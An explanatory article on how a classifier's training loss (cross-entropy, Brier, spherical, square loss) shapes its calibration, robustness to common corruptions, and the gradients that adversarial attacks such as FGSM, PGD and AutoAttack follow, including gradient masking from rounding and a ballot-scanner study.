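# How the training loss affects a probabilistic classifier's robustness to adversarial attacks and input corruption

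## Probability forecasts, scoring rules, attacks and corruptions

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible class. Engineers fit it by minimizing a training loss, which measures how badly the probabilities match the correct label, averaged over many labelled examples. Cross-entropy is the usual loss, and alternatives include the Brier loss and square loss. The choice may affect more than ordinary accuracy, because a classifier in use receives inputs unlike those in its training set. Someone may alter an image to cause an error, or fog, sensor noise or heavy compression may degrade it. The classifier can then pick the wrong class, and the probability it assigns to its pick can stop matching how often the pick is right.

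### From raw scores to probabilities

A neural network that chooses among $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number can change them, but it keeps the classes in the same order. For example, doubling the logits to 4, 0 and 0 raises the first probability to about 0.965. The scale of the logits therefore affects the classifier's confidence but not which class it predicts.

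### Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The idea comes from meteorology. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, Glenn Brier was looking in 1950 for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and the condition he was after now has a precise form. Let $q$ be the true class probabilities for some input, $p$ the forecast, and $\ell(p,k)$ the penalty when class $k$ turns out to be the true one. The expected penalty is

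$$L(p,q) = \sum_k q_k\,\ell(p,k)$$

The rule is proper if $L(q,q) \le L(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution $q$. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$.

Some plausible scoring rules, such as absolute error, are not proper. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of slides from the course Introduction to Machine Learning, includes the two-class case. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 and the forecaster reports $\pi$. The expected absolute error is $0.7(1-\pi) + 0.3\pi$, or $0.7 - 0.4\pi$, which keeps falling until $\pi$ reaches 1, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 1. Counting errors (a penalty of 1 for a wrong class, 0 for a right one) is proper but not strictly proper, because every report above one half has the same expected penalty.

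Work on classifiers often uses three strictly proper scoring rules. The true class is $c$, and $y_k$ is the one-hot label, equal to 1 when $k = c$ and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{log: } -\ln p_c \qquad \text{Brier: } \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2 \qquad \text{spherical: } \frac{-p_c}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

The log loss is the same as cross-entropy with a one-hot label. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives all three with the opposite sign, as rewards to maximize, which continues to cause confusion in this literature.

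The scoring rules depend on different features of a forecast. With three classes, the first of them correct, the forecasts (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a log loss of 0.511, because the log loss depends only on the probability of the true class. The Brier loss is 0.32 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so it penalizes one strong rival class more than two weak ones. The spherical loss does too (−0.832 against −0.905). The Brier loss can never exceed 2 and the spherical loss stays between −1 and 0, but the log loss has no upper bound. It is 4.6 when the true class has probability 0.01 and 9.2 when it has probability 0.0001.

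### One ideal answer, several ways to miss it

Strict propriety has a geometric form that explains what a change of loss can and cannot do. For each strictly proper rule, the excess of the expected loss over its lowest possible value is a divergence, a distance-like quantity that is zero only when forecast and truth coincide:

$$L(p,q) - L(q,q) = d(q,p)$$

The Brier case takes a couple of lines to check. The label $y_k$ is 1 with probability $q_k$, so the expected value of $(p_k - y_k)^2$ is $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. The second term does not involve the forecast. Subtracting it leaves

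$$d(q,p) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities. The same subtraction for the log loss gives $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and for the spherical loss $\lVert q \rVert - \sum_k q_k p_k / \lVert p \rVert$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares.

All three are Bregman divergences. Such a divergence starts from a convex (bowl-shaped) function $F$ and measures how far $F$ at the point $q$ lies above the flat tangent drawn at the point $p$:

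$$D_F(q,p) = F(q) - F(p) - \nabla F(p)\cdot(q-p)$$

The Brier loss comes from setting $F(p) = \sum_k p_k^2$, the log loss from $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, and the spherical loss from $\lVert p \rVert$. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when a strictly convex $F$ generates it.

For every strictly proper loss, only the true class probabilities minimize the expected loss. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimization, switching from cross-entropy to the Brier loss would therefore not change the classifier's predictions, even under attack. Any effect of the switch must come from limited data, an insufficiently flexible network or imperfect optimization.

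In practice, a network's forecasts fall well short of the true probabilities. Scoring rules penalize the same error differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders even with infinite data. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.01, and one forecast gives it 0.0001 while another gives it 0.05. The excess log loss is 0.036 for the first forecast and 0.025 for the second, so the log loss favours the second. The excess Brier loss is 0.0002 for the first and 0.0032 for the second, so the Brier loss favours the first. A network that cannot match the true probabilities will therefore learn different forecasts under the two losses.

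A result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains the disagreement. With two classes, every proper loss amounts to a weighted sum, over all thresholds $t$, of the losses from wrong decisions by someone who acts only if the forecast exceeds $t$. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. The log loss (cross-entropy) gives threshold $t$ a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, so it is very sensitive to the difference between events that are rare and events that almost never happen.

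Finite training data create a second gap. Each training label is a single class, so a network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its confidence toward 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. Late in training, the log loss on test images worsened while the test error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, cautions more generally that properness does not determine accuracy on finite samples, the speed of optimization, or calibration when the model cannot represent the true probabilities. The effect of a loss on training and robustness is therefore as much an empirical question as a mathematical one.

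### Brier loss on probabilities, square loss on raw outputs

Two of the losses that researchers compare with cross-entropy both involve squared errors, and the names invite confusion. The Brier loss applies the square to the softmax probabilities. Square loss, as the term is used here, skips the softmax and compares the raw outputs with a numerical code $t$ for the true class:

$$\sum_k (z_k - t_k)^2$$

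The simplest code is the one-hot label itself, though other codes are possible.

With the target code (1, 0, 0), raw outputs of 1, 0 and 0 have a square loss of zero, so training stops there. Softmax turns the same outputs into a probability of only 0.576 for the first class, with a Brier loss of 0.27, so training with the Brier loss would keep widening the gap between the logits. Adding 10 to each of the outputs 2, 0 and 0 leaves the softmax probabilities and the Brier loss (0.068) unchanged but raises the square loss from 1 to 321.

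Square loss fixes both the position and the scale of the outputs, while a loss on softmax probabilities favors ever larger gaps between outputs and does not depend on their position. However, the raw outputs of a square-loss network need not be positive or sum to one, so judging the network's calibration requires first choosing a way to convert them to probabilities.

### Judging the probabilities on test data

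The log loss and the Brier loss are also used to evaluate trained classifiers on held-out test data, where the average log loss is usually called the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Each combines two qualities in one measure: how well the classifier distinguishes the classes, and how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

The second quality on its own is calibration. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted class. Following Guo and colleagues, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct: of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite sample has enough predictions at each exact confidence, so the usual estimate, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ equal-width bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

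$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Two hypothetical classifiers for a two-class problem each get 90% of cases right, and no input is easier than any other. One always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, and the other always gives 0.90. A third classifier has learned nothing. It always outputs 0.50 and is right half the time, because the classes are equally common.

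| Probability given to the chosen class | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.470 | 0.196 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.325 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |

For the first classifier the arithmetic of the log loss is $-0.9 \ln 0.99 - 0.1 \ln 0.01$. The one case in ten that it gets wrong supplies 98% of the total. The gap between the first two rows is exactly the divergence from the previous pages of theory: 0.145 for the log loss, which is the KL divergence between 0.9 and 0.99, and 0.016 for the Brier loss, which is twice the square of 0.09. Relative to its own scale the log loss reacts far more strongly to overconfidence. (Some authors halve the Brier loss in the two-class case, which would turn 0.196 and 0.180 into 0.098 and 0.090.)

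The last column shows why ECE alone is misleading. The useless third classifier has an ECE of zero, the same as the good second one and better than the first, which is right nine times in ten. Forecasters have long known about this problem. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a weather forecast that repeats the historical frequencies for the date. It is calibrated by construction but usually lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are too spread out to be informative. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated.

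On an artificial ten-class problem with heavily unbalanced training data, Sarkar found that several losses produced small ECE values at a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) near 0.16. The models were calibrated because they were nearly guessing. Their log and Brier losses were close to those of a uniform forecast over ten classes, which are $\ln 10$ (about 2.30) and 0.9.

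Averaging within bins can also hide errors. If a classifier always outputs a confidence of 0.90 and is right on all of one half of the inputs and 80% of the other half, its ECE is zero, although a better forecast would assign the two halves different confidences. Accuracy can fall toward chance under attack or corruption, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a classifier is performing well. It should be reported with accuracy and a proper score.

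### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence like the first classifier's is easy to correct with temperature scaling, which multiplies all logits by a single positive number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the usual method, which is to choose the $\beta$ that minimizes cross-entropy on a fresh set of labelled examples. This problem is convex, and it has a single solution as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on that set. If it makes none, the fit pushes confidence to the maximum, which is a danger when the set is small.

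Since $\beta$ is positive, temperature scaling preserves the order of the logits and therefore the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, among methods that apply a linear map to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a predicted class.

For the classifier that always outputs 0.99, the logit gap between the two classes is $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output is 0.90, which requires a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The fit therefore gives $\beta \approx 2.20/4.60 \approx 0.48$, and applying this $\beta$ to the first row of the table produces the second.

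Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the deep networks of the day were badly overconfident, while older, smaller ones were not, and Mattei and Loureiro still describe modern deep classifiers as often overconfident. Temperature scaling matters when comparing training losses because one loss may simply produce larger logits than another. If a single temperature fitted after training removes the whole difference in calibration, the loss changed little besides the scale of the logits. Minderer and colleagues similarly note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that temperature scaling removes a major confounder when comparing the calibration of different models.

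Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples used to fit $\beta$ come from the same distribution as the test examples, so a $\beta$ fitted on clean photographs may not suit foggy ones.

### Attacks: the worst change within a limit

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers define "slightly" by fixing a set of permitted changes. The most common set is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original image, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which is 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, or about 3% of the range. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses this limit for both datasets and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.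 Other tests limit the $\ell_2$ norm of the change, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack in common use. Training computes how the loss changes with the network's weights. An attacker computes how it changes with the input $x$, keeps only the sign of that gradient for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

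$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x,c)\bigr)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The paper argues that the attack works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If so, the loss rises by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which has 3,072 terms for a CIFAR image. In one of the paper's tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the attack made the probabilities badly wrong as well as the labels.

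Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. From the current image the attacker takes a smaller step of size $\alpha$, clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and goes again:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},c))\bigr)$$

Here $\Pi$ denotes the clipping, and the attack often starts from a random point inside the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images attacked anew at each training step (adversarial training). It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps.

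Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attack of a stated size. The measured figure depends on how good the attack is, and it is an upper bound on the true value because the attack may miss a misclassified point inside the ball of allowed perturbations. This is a particular problem when comparing losses, because projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient of a loss, and a change in training can make that gradient a poor guide to misclassified points without making the classifier more robust.

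Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack to reduce the hazard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed two features of ordinary PGD for inflated results, the fixed step size and the reliance on cross-entropy as the loss to climb. AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- A version of PGD on cross-entropy that chooses its own step size. It begins at $2\varepsilon$ and halves the step at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, restarting from the best point so far.
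- The same procedure on a loss built from logit differences, run once for each of nine wrong target classes $t$. The loss is $-(z_c - z_t)$ divided by $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2$, where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Shifting or rescaling all the logits leaves it unchanged.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
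- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times with trial changes.

The gradient-based attacks get 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than originally reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

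Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and do not claim that it finds every weakness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets up a public leaderboard around AutoAttack and also invites adaptive attacks, which are tailored to one particular defence. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on tiny CIFAR images do not carry over to larger ones. The first objection concerns which attackers one should worry about, and 8/255 can still serve as a common standard for comparing two losses. The second is more troubling for such comparisons because much of the evidence on losses comes from small images.

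### Corruptions: the average over ordinary damage

Researchers still use the distinction between adversarial and corruption robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) drew in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Adversarial robustness is performance under the worst small change, tailored to the model. Corruption robustness is average performance over a range of changes, such as fog, made without reference to any model. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against $\ell_\infty$ attacks that other researchers had already bypassed still made classifiers substantially more stable under ordinary image changes.

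Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet. These cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and include motion blur, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image. The benchmark is meant for testing networks that were not trained on these corruptions. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller version based on CIFAR-10.

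The summary figure is the mean corruption error. For each corruption $c$ one adds up the classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network that serves as the baseline:

$$\text{corruption error}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The division stops hard corruptions from dominating easy ones. The final score is the mean over the 15 kinds of corruption, as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7 in the 2019 tests, with 57 on brightness changes and 89 on frosted-glass blur.

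A network can have a low mean corruption error simply because it is accurate on clean images. ResNet-50 made about 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) but about 77% as many on corrupted ones, so it lost much of its advantage as the images got worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error to measure how much performance degrades. By that measure, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. The relative version is often more informative for comparing losses, since a loss that improves clean accuracy will tend to improve the original measure too.

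Neither version takes the predicted probabilities into account, and neither does robust accuracy. One has to compute the log loss, Brier loss and ECE on the corrupted images to learn whether a classifier's confidence falls with its accuracy as a corruption such as fog gets more severe.

Wrong training labels damage what the network learns but leave the test images clean, and a loss that copes well with them is not necessarily robust to changes in the images. In one set of experiments, Sarkar trains models with flipped labels and tests them on clean inputs. In another, Sarkar trains models on clean data and adds noise or attacks to the test inputs.

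## How the training loss shapes the gradient an attacker follows

FGSM and PGD change an image by following the gradient of a loss with respect to its pixels. The chain rule factors that gradient into the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits and the derivative of the logits with respect to the pixels. The attacker's choice of loss appears only in the first factor, which can be derived exactly. The second factor depends on the trained weights, and therefore on the training loss. Researchers often use cross-entropy both to train a classifier and to attack it, which makes the two roles of the loss easy to confuse.

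### From the loss to the logits

Let $y$ be the one-hot label. Apart from a constant, a strictly proper loss equals the Bregman divergence $D_F(y,p)$ of its convex function $F$. Sarkar differentiates this with respect to the probabilities and gets $H(p)(p-y)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, which measures how sharply the bowl curves at $p$. The softmax adds one more factor. Raising logit $k$ slightly raises $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(1-p_k)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_j p_k$. If the matrix $J(p)$ collects these rates, then

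$$\nabla_z \ell = J(p)\,H(p)\,(p-y)$$

For the log loss, $H$ has the entries $1/p_k$ on its diagonal. They cancel the factors $p_k$ in $J$, and the whole expression reduces to $p - y$. For the Brier loss, $H$ is just twice the identity matrix, so nothing cancels:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = 2p_k\Bigl[(p_k - y_k) - \sum_j p_j(p_j-y_j)\Bigr]$$

Because the factor $p_k$ remains in the gradient, a class with a probability near zero has almost no gradient, even when it is the correct class.

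Sarkar also shows that if the curvature of $F$ never exceeds $M$, the logit gradient is never longer than $M/\sqrt{2}$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for the Brier loss. Sarkar warns that this bound does not guarantee robustness, because it applies to the logits, and a network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in its logits.

With two classes everything depends on one number, the margin $m$, which is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other. The true-class probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the derivative becomes

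$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = -\,w(p)\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight on each decision threshold in Schervish's result: $1/(p(1-p))$ for the log loss, 4 for the Brier loss, and $1/N^3$ for the spherical loss, where $N = \sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$ is the length of the probability vector. The gradient sizes are therefore $1-p$, $4p(1-p)^2$ and $p(1-p)^2/N^3$, respectively.

| True-class probability $p$ | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
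|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |

The log-loss gradient vanishes only when the classifier is confidently right, while the Brier and spherical gradients also vanish when it is confidently wrong. The Brier gradient is the log-loss gradient times $4p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 1.

### How far the logits grow in training

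For an example that the network already classifies well, $1-p$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so the log-loss gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$ and the Brier gradient like $4e^{-2m}$. Neither reaches zero, but the Brier gradient shrinks much faster as the margin grows. In a toy calculation, a single margin that starts at zero and follows gradient descent for a total training time of one million units ends near 13.8 under the log loss and near 7.9 under the Brier loss. Real networks share weights between examples, so the exact numbers mean little, but the Brier margin is still roughly half the log-loss margin wherever margins are large and nothing else restrains them.

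Square loss on raw outputs has the derivative $2(z_k - t_k)$ with respect to the output $z_k$. The derivative is zero when the output equals its target $t_k$ and changes sign beyond it, so training pulls an overshooting output back.

The losses also weight training examples differently. An example with a margin of 2 has about 18 times the gradient of an example with a margin of 5 under the log loss, and about 280 times under the Brier loss. When the true-class probability is 0.01, the Brier gradient is 25 times smaller than the log-loss gradient. This should make Brier training less sensitive to wrong labels, but also slower to correct real mistakes. These differences could move the decision boundary, which is the only way a training loss can make a classifier truly more robust.

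Scaling up a classifier's logits doesn't make it more robust, because its decisions stay the same and every adversarial example remains adversarial. But it changes which of those examples a cross-entropy attack can find, as Croce and Hein point out.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also limits the margins. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with and without it, then attacked each network at 4/255 with ordinary FGSM and with a version that corrects for near-zero loss. The correction lowered measured accuracy by 8.71 points without weight decay and 4.48 points with it. The drops for PGD were 0.87 and 0.19 points. Anyone comparing two training losses without accounting for weight decay can therefore mistake its effect for an effect of the loss.

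### Which way the attacker's loss points

Now fix the network and vary only the loss that the attacker maximizes. In the two-class case, the gradient with respect to the image $x$ is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -\,w(p)\,p\,(1-p)^2\,\nabla_x m$$

The factor multiplying $\nabla_x m$ is a negative number for every strictly proper loss with positive $w$, so the gradients differ in length but point the same way. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so it produces the same image whether the attacker uses the log, Brier or spherical loss. The same is true of PGD with many steps. It is also true of AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size based only on whether the loss went up, because all these losses go up exactly when the margin goes down. On a two-class network, any difference between such attacks must come from rounding.

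With three or more classes, the gradients of the log loss and the Brier loss point in different directions. Suppose a network gives the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the first class is correct. The gradient of each loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the two rival logits, measured relative to the true logit. The log loss weights them 0.3 and 0.1, a ratio of 3 to 1. The Brier loss weights them 0.264 and 0.048, a ratio of 5.5 to 1, so the Brier attack concentrates more on the leading rival. If brightening a pixel raises the leading rival by 1 unit and lowers the weaker one by 4, the log-loss gradient is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so FGSM darkens the pixel. The Brier gradient is $0.264 - 0.192 = 0.072$, so FGSM brightens it.

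Square loss creates a different problem, because increasing it can move the input away from the decision boundary. If the code is (1, 0, 0) and the outputs are (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), the fastest way to increase the loss is to raise the first output further, which makes the correct prediction harder to change.

Switching to cross-entropy avoids that problem but can fail in another way. Consider a 100-class network with a raw output of 1 for the true class, 0.5 for its nearest rival and 0 for the other 98. Softmax spreads the probability so thinly that the nearest rival gets less than 2% of the total weight on rivals, and the attack pushes mostly toward the 98 classes that are further behind. Such a network can look more robust under ordinary PGD than under AutoAttack.

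Researchers who compare training losses often use the same attack loss on all the models. Sarkar, for instance, maximizes cross-entropy against every model, regardless of its training loss. But the models can still differ in the scale of their logits, which affects the strength of a cross-entropy attack.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient works as well as a large one. But neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 24 binary digits. Once the margin $m$ passes $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6, the term $e^{-m}$ falls below $2^{-24}$, and adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed true-class probability $p$ is then exactly 1, so the true-class part of the log-loss gradient, $p-1$, is exactly 0.

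The gradient component for the rival logit is $e^{-m}$ itself, which stays nonzero at larger margins because 32-bit numbers can represent values on their own down to about $10^{-38}$ at full precision. Between margins of about 16.6 and 87, an attacker therefore still gets a direction, but it only accounts for raising the rival logit, not for lowering the true one. Above that range, the whole gradient can vanish. The Brier gradient is proportional to $e^{-2m}$, so it underflows at about half that margin.

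Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, traced a vanishing gradient by hand in a network that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8. The second class's probability should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the softmax division returned 0, and the gradient was zero. For a similar-looking image with a margin of 36.6, the second class's probability was $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ and the gradient was nonzero.

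If the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients are uninformative, even though misclassified inputs lie nearby.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, worked this way. It trained a network on logits divided by a constant, which left the network with very large softmax inputs. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled those inputs back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to classify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a class they chose. In a fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they built three new attacks that succeeded every time against defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

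Croce and Hein repeated the test on a later CIFAR-10 network, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate measurement of robustness. On the full test set, the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the whole suite reduced it to 40.22%.

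### Attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits

One remedy is to remove the softmax from the attack. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true logit:

$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \ne c} z_i - z_c$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient does not shrink as confidence grows, and in the two-class case it points the same way as the gradient of every strictly proper loss. However, its value still grows with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides by another logit difference:

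$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_c - \max_{i \neq c} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 10, 8 and 4 give $-2/6$, and so do logits of 100, 80 and 40. For a correctly classified input the loss lies between −1 and 0. The denominator favours points where the top two classes are close together and the third is far behind, which biases the search toward changing the decision. AutoAttack uses the targeted version of this loss.

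Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness with a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. The choice of loss mattered far more on one CIFAR-10 defence, where 89.48% of test images survived the cross-entropy attack and none survived targeted DLR. On every model, targeted DLR left accuracy at most 12 percentage points higher than the best attack did.

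Other fixes keep cross-entropy and change its inputs. Lee and Chandrakasan found that attackers with full access to the network did best by targeting the second most likely class $t$ and minimizing $-\ln p_t$. This works because the log-loss gradient is near 1 when $p_t$ is near 0, as the table of gradients shows. The same attack with the Brier loss would start from a vanishing gradient. On a wide residual network trained on TinyImageNet, the change cut accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 from 19.78% to 3.36%.

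*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the logits separately for each image. An earlier version of the method divided them by the gap between the top two logits, making that gap 1. At every step, the 2025 version recomputes the gap that minimizes the worst-case rounding error relative to the size of the gradient. Too large a gap makes $1-p$ tiny, and too small a gap shrinks the gradient because the scaling factor multiplies it. For two classes the best gap is about 1.28, so the old choice of 1 was already close, and the measured gains over it are small.

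With 100 steps, the new loss reduced the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the $\ell_\infty$ comparison to 65.95%, against 65.87% for AutoAttack with at least 4,900 steps. No single loss gave the strongest attack on every network. DLR was weaker than plain cross-entropy on all five networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the new loss left accuracy at 47.05% and AutoAttack left it at 39.76%, so an attack with accurate gradients can still miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds.

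### The ballot-reading study

Mahmood and colleagues asked whether a dishonest printer could produce ballots that look blank but register as marked on a machine-learning scanner. Because the task has two classes, attacks on cross-entropy and on the logit difference should behave identically without rounding errors, which makes the task a clean test of the effect of rounding.

The Gray-B dataset contains 42,679 greyscale images of blank and filled bubbles, and Gray-C adds 423,703 generated borderline marks. Networks trained on either set classified at least 99.9% of ordinary bubbles correctly, except for a simple linear model trained on Gray-C. Such an easy task lets margins grow very large. On the first step of a PGD attack on ResNet-20 (a 20-layer network) trained on Gray-B, the gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

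They then ran AutoAttack's step-adjusting PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, once with cross-entropy and once with the numerator of DLR. They left out the denominator because it requires a third class. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy, in percent, at each limit on the change per pixel.

| Training set | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
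| Gray-B | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gray-B | Logit difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Gray-C | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 255/255 the attacker may set every pixel to any value, and could replace a blank bubble with a picture of a filled one. No real classifier could withstand that, so an accuracy of 100% at this limit means the cross-entropy attack failed completely. The Gray-C network is more worrying in practice, because a tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported 64.7% robust accuracy at 16/255 for a network that gets every attacked image wrong at 4/255.

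The linear model and CaiT, a transformer, had almost the same accuracy under both attacks, so the study shows that two-class problems can mask gradients under standard training with no defence, but not that they always do. Lee and Chandrakasan had described near-zero loss in conventionally trained networks five years earlier, although Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers.

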